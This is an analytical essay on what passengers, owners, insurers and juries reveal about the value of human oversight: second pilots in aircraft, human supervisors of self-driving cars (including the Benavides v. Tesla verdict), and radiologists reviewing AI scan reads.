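American and European law requires two pilots on large passenger aircraft, so airlines can't sell cheaper tickets for flights with one, and researchers can't use fares to measure how much passengers value the second. Surveys can only record what people say about single-pilot flights that they can't yet book. Small private jets provide better evidence, because the owners of some models may legally fly alone and have to decide whether a copilot is worth the money.

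### What the second pilot does

The autopilot steers for most of an airline flight, while the pilots monitor it, talk to air traffic controllers and watch for trouble. The pilots also check each other's work, and either can land the plane if the other falls ill. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a study of single-pilot operations for the EU's aviation regulator, cites American accident data from the 1980s. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot regained control of the aircraft.

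Pilots seldom collapse without warning, but they are often not at their best. In a survey for the same project, crew members reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, and Rutten and colleagues assume it includes severe tiredness. A second pilot may therefore be useful mostly on flights that don't appear in accident statistics.

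### What removing a pilot would save

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed single-pilot cruise, in which one pilot flies alone during the middle of a long flight while the other sleeps. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and manufacturers hope to reduce the number of extra pilots.

The savings from single-pilot cruise may be small. In the companion study, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) expected no economic benefit unless regulators let pilots work longer shifts, and found no sign that regulators would. Airlines would still have to pay for new cockpit systems and training.

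An airline would save more by removing the second pilot altogether. Stewart and Harris report in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019) that crews account for up to 13% of an airline's non-fuel operating costs. On a plane with two pilots and three cabin crew, the pilots account for about 67% of the crew costs. One pilot therefore accounts for at most about 4% of non-fuel operating costs (0.13 × 0.67 ÷ 2), or roughly $15 of the average return fare of $351 in 2017. Airlines earned an average profit of only $7.54 per passenger that year, so even a saving of this size would tempt them.

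Published estimates of the total saving are hard to reconcile. Stewart and Harris cite savings of up to $60 billion a year from flying with one pilot. Nusca (2017), in *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly*, reports an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS of $35 billion from flying with no pilots.

A rough calculation suggests that a well-informed passenger would pay the $15 for a second pilot. Suppose a pilot suddenly becomes unable to fly once in every million flight hours, the order of magnitude that Rutten and colleagues give for pilots aged 55 to 65, and that everyone on board dies if nobody can take over. Flying with only one pilot then adds a four-in-a-million risk of death to a return trip with four hours in the air. If a passenger values her life at $10 million, as governments often do in such calculations, avoiding that risk is worth $40 to her. If the airline would pay $2 million for each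 death, the second pilot reduces its expected liability by $8 per passenger, and fares would have to cover the other $7.

Those results depend heavily on the assumptions. If an automatic system could land the plane safely in nine out of ten cases, the $40 would fall to $4. It would fall to about $2 if the calculation used the much lower rate of medical incapacitation from the report on single-pilot operations, 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that a second pilot catches, which nobody has reliably counted.

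### What passengers say

UBS surveyed 8,000 people in 2017 about planes with no pilot at all. They came from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Australia, according to Mic's *Self-flying planes could save us money*. Fox Business' *Airlines and passengers to benefit from pilotless planes, says new study* reports that 54% were unlikely to take such a flight and 17% would try it. Half would not buy a ticket even if it was cheaper. UBS thought American fares could fall by 11% if airlines had no new costs and passed on the entire saving. It expected smaller cuts in Europe, 4% on average and 8% at the low-cost airline Ryanair, according to the South China Morning Post.

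On a $300 American ticket, the saving would be $33. Airlines could earn a large oversight premium if half of passengers would really give up $33 to have pilots on board. The survey answers may not show that they would, because respondents gave up no money by refusing an imaginary flight, and "cheaper" could mean $5 or $200. Respondents also had to picture a kind of plane with no safety record, whereas a regulator would presumably approve one only after years of tests and cargo flights.

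An airline also doesn't need to persuade every traveller to fly without pilots. If half of them would do so for a lower fare, one airline could easily fill its seats with them. Its competitors would then have to charge the remaining travellers enough to cover the cost of pilots, and those travellers would have to decide whether pilots were worth the higher fare.

A newer survey suggests that evidence of safety would change many people's minds. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), from Kingston University in London, collected 312 responses online, 93% from people aged 18 to 34. Only 23% said they would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft, but 78% said they were likely or highly likely to do so if its safety record was better than that of aircraft flown by humans. Most of these respondents seem to want a pilot because they believe one makes flying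 safer, and any premium they would pay for that reason could disappear once software had a better record.

Removing one pilot seems to worry people less than removing both. Stewart and Harris surveyed 117 people in Britain, again without trying to make the sample representative. Of the 109 who gave complete answers, 45.9% were willing to take a short flight with a single pilot, 5.5% were unsure and 48.6% were unwilling. Respondents also rated their willingness to accept a single pilot for a fare 20% or 50% lower. Stewart and Harris used these ratings to see which attitudes go together, and don't report how many people each discount would have persuaded. An airline that saved about 4% by removing a pilot could not afford either discount.

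Stewart and Harris had first held four focus groups with 18 people in total. One participant said they would "rather pay more and be super safe", while another said they would worry less about safety on a luxurious flight with good meals and a reclining chair. Every group brought up the 2015 Germanwings disaster, in which a copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the airliner.

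Hanaran, Angelo and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring willingness to fly onboard aircraft*, found almost no preference for a second pilot. They collected 254 responses through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants' average rating of their willingness to fly was 1.01 with two pilots, 0.97 with one pilot and ordinary automation, and 0.96 with one pilot and AI. The differences were not statistically significant. People paid a little to answer an online questionnaire may not think hard about each option, so this result is no better a guide to ticket sales than the refusals in the UBS survey.

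### What passengers do

Airliners used to carry a third crew member, the flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that new jets could fly safely without one, and the job gradually disappeared as airlines replaced their older planes. The law sets only a minimum, so an airline could still advertise a third person in the cockpit and charge more for it. Airlines don't do this today, which suggests they see little demand for it. But this is weak evidence of how much passengers value the second pilot, because a third person adds less safety than a second.

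Fares from the years when planes with and without flight engineers were both flying would be better evidence, though still hard to interpret. The planes with flight engineers were generally older and noisier and used more fuel, and passengers may have cared more about the departure time than about any of these differences. A fair test would need the same type of aircraft on the same route, with crews of different sizes.

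Passengers' reactions to crashes give some idea of how strongly they respond to safety in general. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied US airlines and found that crashes had little or no effect on demand for the airline involved before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and only weak evidence of lost customers in the years after that. Passengers may have been reasonable, because one crash is weak evidence of the risk of the next flight. But to profit from being safer, an airline needs customers who notice differences much smaller than a crash.

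Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and many travellers said they would never board one. Ashley Nunes, a research fellow at Harvard Law School quoted in R Street Institute's *Flying solo*, points out that they are flying on it today. He says "cash is king" for the average consumer, so he expects fares to decide whether people accept a single pilot too.

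Nunes was giving an opinion rather than sales figures, and some passengers may not have known which plane they had booked. Boeing had also corrected the software involved in the crashes before the plane returned. Still, his example is a good reason to doubt people who say they would refuse a flight at any price. He also doubts that fares would fall much, because removing people can mean spending more on safety oversight.

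### Why the legal minimum has held

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the two studies by Rutten and colleagues to find out whether flights with fewer pilots could be as safe as flights with two. EASA concluded in 2025 that single-pilot cruise cannot be shown to be equally safe in current cockpits.

Much of the problem is how quickly someone could take over. In simulations, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. The cameras and body sensors that Rutten and colleagues reviewed were slower and less accurate than a fellow pilot, especially when the pilot being monitored was only partly impaired. The pilot asleep in the rest area would then have to wake up, and grogginess can impair judgment for up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the simulator found it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period during an emergency.

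A pilot alone in the cockpit also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulation, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned. Drowsiness is harder to spot when nobody is in the next seat. The study also covered toilet breaks, because a pilot flying alone could not leave the controls during the other pilot's two-and-a-half-hour rest.

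Not every result favoured the second pilot. In another simulation, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, although that pilot was awake and back in the cockpit before the fire began. European rules already let a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies alone. Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of every system in development, so better equipment might solve some of these problems.

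The burden of proof was on manufacturers to show EASA that single-pilot cruise is as safe as cruise with two pilots, and they could not. This requirement protects the second pilot's job much more strongly than passenger demand ever has. An airline can include both salaries in its fares without fear of being undercut by a rival that employs half as many pilots.

EASA now wants airlines to try new cockpit technology with both pilots still on board. It thinks a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots and reduces their workload might eventually make smaller crews possible, if data from normal flights show that it improves safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation. Transport unions are campaigning to keep at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* calls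 smaller crews cost-cutting sold as innovation, though the unions also have jobs to protect.

### Owners who can fly alone

Certain small jets, including the HondaJet and the Pilatus PC-24, are approved for a single pilot if equipment such as the autopilot is working. An owner who hires a copilot for one of these jets pays for a second pilot the law does not require. He is also an unusually good judge of the copilot's value, because he knows how hard the plane is to fly, he can see whether the copilot is paying attention, and his own life is at stake.

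For four decades, some American pilots could fly alone in certain jets that officially needed two pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted the first exemption for Cessna's Citation 500 series in 1984, partly to reduce operators' costs. It ended the practice in September 2026. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the decision affects roughly 1,250 aircraft.

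Pilots had to train for the exemption that let them fly Citations alone, so those who used it went to some trouble to do without a copilot. Their industry has tried to get the exemption back since losing it. Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* that the FAA is open to a new way to allow single-pilot flights, which would require more training and perhaps changes to the aircraft. Owners who would pay for the training and any changes evidently value a copilot at less than the copilot costs.

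A second pilot costs much more per person on a small jet than on an airliner. If a copilot costs $1,000 for a day trip with four people on board, that is $250 each, compared with about $15 on an airline trip. The protection each person gets may be similar. So an owner can sensibly refuse to pay for a copilot on his own jet and still want two pilots when he flies on an airline.

Owners may also undervalue the copilot, because pilots can overestimate their own skill and don't pay for all the harm a crash does to others. A Citation crash near San Diego in May 2025 killed the six people on board and injured eight on the ground.

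The FAA's reasons for ending the single-pilot training exemptions are limited evidence of a copilot's value. *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that exempted jets flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of similar Cessna jets approved for one pilot. Both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison can't show how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown. If each exempted jet flew twice as many hours, the two groups would have about the same hourly accident rate. The pilots' associations have asked to see the underlying data.

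The FAA's review also found that much of the required checking was a formality. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) describes incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of simulator and improper proficiency checks, some with falsified records. In one category of training provider, 13 of the 14 exemption holders lost their exemption or could not extend it. The pilot in the San Diego crash had received an improper check six months earlier, though investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash.

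Another Citation crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, in December 2025, killing all seven people on board. The jet required a copilot, and the pilot's son, who was on the flight, had a private pilot's licence but was not qualified for that role. Investigators have not determined the cause of this crash either. At least two people on board were licensed pilots, but only one was qualified to oversee the flight, so counting licences would overstate the oversight on board.

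### How an insurance quote could price the copilot

An insurer could show how much it values a copilot by quoting the same owner two premiums for the same jet, one for flying alone and one for always flying with a qualified copilot. Suppose, using invented figures, that the premiums are $60,000 and $45,000 a year and the copilot costs $80,000 a year. The lower premium would cover $15,000 of that cost, so the owner would have to value the copilot's other benefits at $65,000 or more to justify the expense.

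The two quotes would have to be for the same main pilot and the same amount of cover. An owner who flies alone may be an amateur, while two-person crews are often professionals, so a difference in premiums could partly reflect the captain's experience rather than the copilot's presence. Insurers can also limit how much they will pay after a crash when a pilot flies alone, or refuse cover altogether. In those cases, the premium would understate how much the copilot matters to them.

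A quote would also reflect only the losses an insurer expects to pay, so it would leave out most of what the owner's life is worth to him and, if the policy limit is low, some of the harm to people on the ground. And an insurer that relies on a pilot's training records can't price the risk correctly if an examiner has falsified them.

UBS expected insurance premiums for airliners to fall once pilots were gone, because human error causes most accidents. But UBS left out the accidents that pilots prevent. In an insurer's claims records, the 51 airline flights that a second pilot rescued in the 1980s would look much like uneventful flights. To know whether pilots prevent more accidents than they cause, insurers would need claims data from aircraft flying without them. Car insurers are already gathering such data on automated driving, but no airline can legally carry passengers without pilots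 to produce it.

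## Self-driving cars: where customers and insurers favour the software

No airline can sell a flight without pilots, but passengers in San Francisco can already order a driverless taxi from Waymo, Google's self-driving car company. They can compare its price with the price of a ride with a human driver, so their choices are better evidence of what they prefer than survey answers.

A driverless taxi handles the whole trip, and nobody inside has to be ready to take over. Driver assistance also steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and step in when the software makes a mistake. Tesla sells two such systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving, and owners have to supervise both.

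A typical Uber driver drives the car himself rather than overseeing software, so a passenger who picks Waymo over Uber is choosing software over a human worker. Her choice doesn't show what she would pay for a person to watch the software.

### What passengers paid in San Francisco

Obi, whose app compares taxi fares, has published two studies of prices in the San Francisco area. The first used data from nearly 90,000 rides, according to In Business Magazine's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. The second simulated more than 94,000 ride requests between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026. Traders Union's *Robotaxi vs Uber* gives average fares from both studies. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) adds Tesla's average, and Obi (2026) gives the medians.

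| Service | Who drives | Average fare, April 2025 | Average fare, turn of 2026 | Median fare, turn of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Software alone | $20.43 | $19.69 | $17.25 |
| Uber | A person | $15.58 | $17.47 | $14.94 |
| Lyft | A person | $14.44 | $15.47 | $12.99 |
| Tesla | Software with a human monitor | not yet operating | $8.17 | $7.39 |

In April 2025 the average Waymo ride cost 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft. By the turn of the year it cost 12.7% more than an Uber and 27.3% more than a Lyft. Waymo's average fare fell by 74 cents, while Uber's rose by $1.89 and Lyft's by $1.03, so most of the change came from rides with human drivers becoming more expensive. Part of the change may be seasonal, since the second study ran from Thanksgiving to New Year. Waymo's median fare, which a few very expensive trips can't distort, was about 15% above Uber's and 33% above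 Lyft's.

Tips could offset some of the remaining price gap. A passenger who would have tipped an Uber driver $3 paid less, on average, by taking a Waymo.

Later evidence is less precise. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reported in August that Zoox, another driverless taxi company, could charge more than Uber. Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026) describes data showing that human drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Passengers switching to driverless taxis could explain the decline, but so could other changes in the market.

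### Why passengers paid more for an empty driver's seat

Scarcity probably explains much of Waymo's higher price. Molla's *As the race for autonomy heats up* reported that Waymo had only 1,500 cars across all its cities in May 2025 and sold more than 250,000 rides a week. That is about 24 rides per car a day. Waymo's passengers also waited longest for a car. At peak hours, its average fare was about $9.50 above Uber's and $11 above Lyft's, roughly double the usual gaps.

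A company with few cars only has to attract the passengers who most want to ride in them. If one passenger in ten would pay $5 extra for a driverless car, and Waymo has enough cars for one in ten, it can charge the extra $5 even if everyone else would prefer a human driver. To fill a larger fleet, it would have to attract less enthusiastic passengers, probably at lower prices. Waymo also charges for scarce cars through a subscription. Popa (2026), in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*, describes a plan with priority matching, free cancellations and 10% credits.

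Novelty also explains some of the higher price. Waymo is popular with tourists, and an Obi executive attributed the price gap partly to excitement about the technology. But in Obi's first survey, 70% of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft. People who try a driverless taxi are more likely to be keen on the idea already, so the figure would probably be lower if everyone had tried one.

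The same executive said that passengers sometimes have a "real preference" for a car without a driver. Privacy is a plausible reason, because a passenger can make a call or sit in silence without a stranger in the front seat. Yet respondents to Obi's second survey listed data privacy among their main worries about robotaxis, so some passengers who prefer to ride without a driver may still worry about their privacy from the company.

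Perceived safety could raise or lower what people will pay. Safety was the most common concern about robotaxis in Obi's second survey, although the share of respondents comfortable with self-driving cars had risen from 35% to 63% since the spring. Waymo's premium over human-driven rides shrank over the same months, so greater comfort did not raise it. People were more cautious when the passenger was a child, with only 47% of women and 57% of men willing to trust a robotaxi to pick one up.

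Tesla's fares are even harder to interpret. Its Bay Area cars had a human monitor and were the cheapest by far, but that does not necessarily mean passengers wanted a discount for riding with one. Axios thought Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. If a monitor earns $20 an hour and the car completes two rides an hour, the monitor's wages alone come to $10 a ride, more than the median fare. Tesla's fares also did not appear to rise with demand, and its small fleet meant long waits. Tesla lacked the permits to run a driverless commercial service in California, so it could not have sold the same ride without a monitor.

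San Francisco's prices show that thousands of people will pay more for a ride with no human driver, but they are not evidence that passengers pay extra for a human who supervises the software. To find out what such a monitor is worth to passengers, a company would have to offer the same car and the same wait both with and without one.

### What Lemonade's discount measures

Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla owners 50% less for every mile they drive with Full Self-Driving switched on. With the owner's permission, Lemonade gets the mileage directly from the car. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reports that the policy was due to start in Arizona in January 2026 and in Oregon a month later. At a hypothetical 10 cents a mile, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would pay $1,200 without the software and $900 if the software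 drove half the miles.

The discount may look like an insurer's judgment that software drives more safely than people. But an owner has to supervise Full Self-Driving, so Lemonade is comparing a person driving alone with software and a person together. Its discount would make sense in either of these invented cases:

| Who drives | Expected claims per mile, case A | Expected claims per mile, case B |
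|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Software with a human supervisor | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Software alone | 8 cents | 4 cents |

In case A, the supervisor prevents 3 cents of claims per mile. In case B, he adds a cent per mile by intervening when he shouldn't. Lemonade offers no price for the bottom row, so we can't tell from its discount which case is closer to the truth.

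The size of the discount is based on Tesla's own figures. Tesla reports 52% fewer crashes overall with Full Self-Driving, with 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer on other roads. A flat 50% discount is therefore generous to someone who uses the software only on highways. Drivers also choose when to switch it on. If they drive themselves in heavy snow or confusing roadworks, manual driving will look more dangerous partly because it includes the hardest miles.

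Lemonade risks its own money on these figures, which gives it a reason to check them. But a new discount can also be a way to attract customers. Several years of claims data from the policy would be better evidence than the price at launch.

Insurance claims involving fully driverless cars could show how the software performs without a supervisor. Insurers would need to compare them with claims against human drivers on the same kinds of road, because Waymo's early taxis avoided highways and some other areas. They would also need to count minor damage that a taxi company pays for without filing a claim, or the fleet would look safer than it is.

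Serious injuries are rare, so this comparison takes many miles. Suppose human drivers cause one serious injury claim per million miles. An equally dangerous driverless fleet would have a 37% chance of completing its first million miles without such a claim, but less than a 1% chance of completing five million without one. A clean record over five million miles would therefore be strong evidence that the software was safer than those drivers, but it would not show whether software with an attentive supervisor was even safer.

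### How a supervisor changes who gets the blame

Even a supervisor who prevents no crashes can reduce what a manufacturer pays. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide, but a county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues) tested whether people generally judge such crashes this way. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup that could override the main driver, and each could be a person or software. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more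 than the software.

The researchers combined ratings of blame and causal responsibility into a score of up to 100. In a study of 382 people, the car or its maker scored 75.6 when software drove alone and 59.5 when a human supervised it. In another study, of 786 people, the machine side scored 68 when the backup was also software and 57.2 when the backup was human. The mistakes were identical in both cases, so the human backup lowered the score even though it was as ineffective as the software one.

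Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, examines what happens when a machine hands control to a person. One set of experiments described a car accident, and the other described a racially biased bail decision that a person made with the help of an algorithm. Participants put most of the fault on the person, even when that person had little chance of performing well after the handover. When one human handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally between them.

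Avery found that people assigned more fault to whichever party they thought more capable of moral choice. This favours manufacturers when a car returns control seconds before a crash, because people may blame the driver for failing to do something almost nobody could do. In a final study, teaching participants about handovers seemed to reduce the bias somewhat.

A person can attract more blame just by having the option to take over. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes experiments on cars that drive themselves without supervision. In one, 136 Norwegian participants read about a crash in which the software was driving. Half learned that the owner could have switched to manual driving. These participants condemned the owner more than the others did and held the manufacturer less liable, although both groups considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner. Experiments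 on robotic surgery, X-rays and investing had similar results.

Another experiment with 454 Americans helps explain why. When a car had a manual mode, participants saw the owner as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine that he could have prevented it. They did so even when they knew the software was less likely than a human to make a mistake.

Of 97 Americans who chose between two hypothetical self-driving cars, most preferred the one with a manual mode, although it cost 10% more and the software drove better than a human. This is only a stated preference, but it suggests that some customers would pay extra for a manual mode even though it makes them easier to blame.

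None of these participants had to decide how much a company should pay. Jurors hear evidence from both sides and follow a judge's instructions, and they may learn things about the manufacturer that a short story leaves out.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

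McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and done more to make sure they were watching. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jury accepted both points. If so, Tesla lost partly because it relied on the driver to supervise Autopilot but made it too easy for him to stop.

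In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at about $129 million, made up of $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share was 33% of each amount:

- $19.5 million to the Benavides estate
- $23.1 million to Angulo

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the total to about $243 million. Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

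The punitive award was a penalty for more than poor supervision. At trial the plaintiffs accused Tesla of mishandling data from the crash, and the jury heard statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, about what self-driving cars would be able to do. Tesla says this evidence prejudiced the jury. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered data the company had said did not exist.

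The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. Business groups and an association of property and casualty insurers also filed a brief supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

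### Safety or someone to blame

McGee's 67% share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owes by about $86 million. Whether Tesla benefited overall depends on the punitive damages. If the full award stands, Tesla will pay $243 million for a crash whose harm the jury valued at $129 million. The states want punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tesla argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million, well below the value of the harm.

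The victims in this case were bystanders, but Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible for a crash would collect nothing from Tesla, and neither would his family. The first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. The driver's share of the blame may therefore protect the manufacturer most when the driver is also the victim.

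An invented example shows the difference between preventing harm and shifting blame. Suppose a car's software, if unsupervised, would cause an average of $1,000 of harm to bystanders over its lifetime, and the manufacturer would have to pay for all of that harm. An inattentive driver supervising the software prevents a tenth of the harm, and juries assign him two-thirds of the fault for the rest. The manufacturer then pays $300 of the remaining $900. It saves $700, but only $100 of that comes from preventing harm. The other $600 falls on the driver, his insurer or victims who are not fully compensated.

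The manufacturer would gain less from making the supervisor more attentive. If better monitoring of the driver prevented nine-tenths of the original harm, $100 would remain, and the manufacturer would pay about $33 of it. The improvement would prevent $800 of harm but save the manufacturer only $267, so the manufacturer would not spend $400 on the monitoring system, even though it would be well worth that to society as a whole. Punitive damages for careless monitoring could correct this, if juries awarded them often enough and courts upheld them.

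Waymo has no driver to share the blame when its software makes a mistake. That gives it a stronger financial reason to prevent crashes, as long as victims can prove their cases and the company can pay. Tesla also wants to remove the human from its taxis, but it would then lose the protection of having a driver who can share the blame. In the example, removing the inattentive supervisor would raise the manufacturer's liability from $300 to $1,000, although total harm would rise by only $100. The manufacturer might therefore keep him in the driver's seat long after he had stopped making the car much safer.

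## Radiology: how juries judge doctors who work with AI

A radiologist, the doctor who interprets X-rays and other scans, usually can't share the blame for a mistake with the company that made the software, as a Tesla driver can after a crash. Most legal experts hold the doctor responsible for the final diagnosis even when software suggested it, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). The doctor's insurer therefore has money at stake in how the doctor uses the software. Few lawsuits have involved medical AI so far, so researchers have asked ordinary Americans to judge invented cases.

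### What the software does and what a patient must prove

American regulators have cleared far more AI tools for imaging than for any other medical specialty, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. These tools mark suspicious areas on a scan or score how likely it is to show disease. Some radiologists see the result before they read the scan, while others read it unaided first and then compare. Screening programmes can also use the scores to decide which scans a radiologist needs to read.

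*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patient who sues over a missed diagnosis must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her as a result. AI mainly complicates the question of breach. A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. American jurors usually decide whether a doctor met that standard after hearing experts hired by each side.

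A radiologist can miss a tumour without being negligent, because some tumours are very hard to see. Jurors struggle to accept this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who explains that by the time of the trial someone has pointed the tumour out and even the jurors can see it. A correct warning from software makes the radiologist's position worse, because it shows that the abnormality was detectable at the time.

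### Overruling a correct warning

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues measured this effect in a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI. They recruited 1,334 American adults. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. Each participant then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient in each version.

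| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it calls clear are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning than against one who used no AI, by 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case. Agreeing with AI that was wrong made no significant difference compared with using no AI.

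Stating the error rates helped the radiologist, though much more in the brain-bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more forgiving once they learn that it makes mistakes. That explanation fits the false alarms well but the 1% miss rate less well, because software that misses so little sounds impressive. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such good software missed the bleed, it must have been very hard to see. Repeating the experiment with a 20% miss rate could distinguish between the two explanations. Stating the higher rate should help the radiologist even more if Bernstein is right, and less if participants were inferring that the bleed was hard to see.

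These results give radiologists a reason to stop disagreeing with the software. A radiologist who overrules a false alarm spares a healthy patient further tests, but nobody sues over that, so no jury gives him credit for it. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients bear the anxiety and cost of the unnecessary follow-up that results when radiologists defer to the software. A radiologist who accepts every warning, partly for fear of a lawsuit, oversees the software in name only. If half of all warnings are false, he sends as many healthy patients as sick ones for more tests.

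### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Changing the workflow might protect a radiologist who disagrees with the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, 2026), Bernstein's group gave 282 people another version of the brain-bleed case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Another doctor then gives the patient a blood thinner, which worsens the bleed and causes permanent brain damage.

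Half the participants learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning, and about 75% (106 of 142) sided with the patient. The others learned that he had read it first without the AI and then again with it, and 53% (74 of 140) sided with the patient. That is close to the result when the radiologist used no AI (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

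The second reading did not help this patient, because the radiologist made the same mistake again. The injury was identical in both versions, so participants were rewarding the procedure.

The researchers did not test why, but they suggest that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. That explanation is odd because the radiologist had overruled the machine. Participants may instead have thought that a doctor who looks only once has not taken a warning seriously. The experiment also changed the number of readings and whether the first came before the AI's answer at the same time, so a hospital can't tell which change it should pay for.

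### What a second reading could be worth

Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices have to weigh the lower liability against the extra reading time. A rough estimate needs four numbers, of which the last two are invented:

- The average radiology claim costs about $140,000 in payments. Insurers' records of 1,403 claims closed between 2016 and 2018 show that 31% ended in a payment, which averaged $452,240, according to TMLT's *Most common medical liability claims and costs*.
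- A second reading cuts payments by 29%, the same proportion by which it cut decisions for the patient in the experiment.
- One scan in 10,000 leads to a claim that the radiologist overruled a correct warning.
- A second reading takes two minutes of a radiologist's time at $240 an hour, or $8.

The saving is then:

- per claim, $140,000 × 0.29 ≈ $41,000
- per scan, $41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ $4.10

Reading every scan twice would therefore lose the hospital about $3.90 a scan. It would cover its cost if about one scan in 5,000 led to such a claim.

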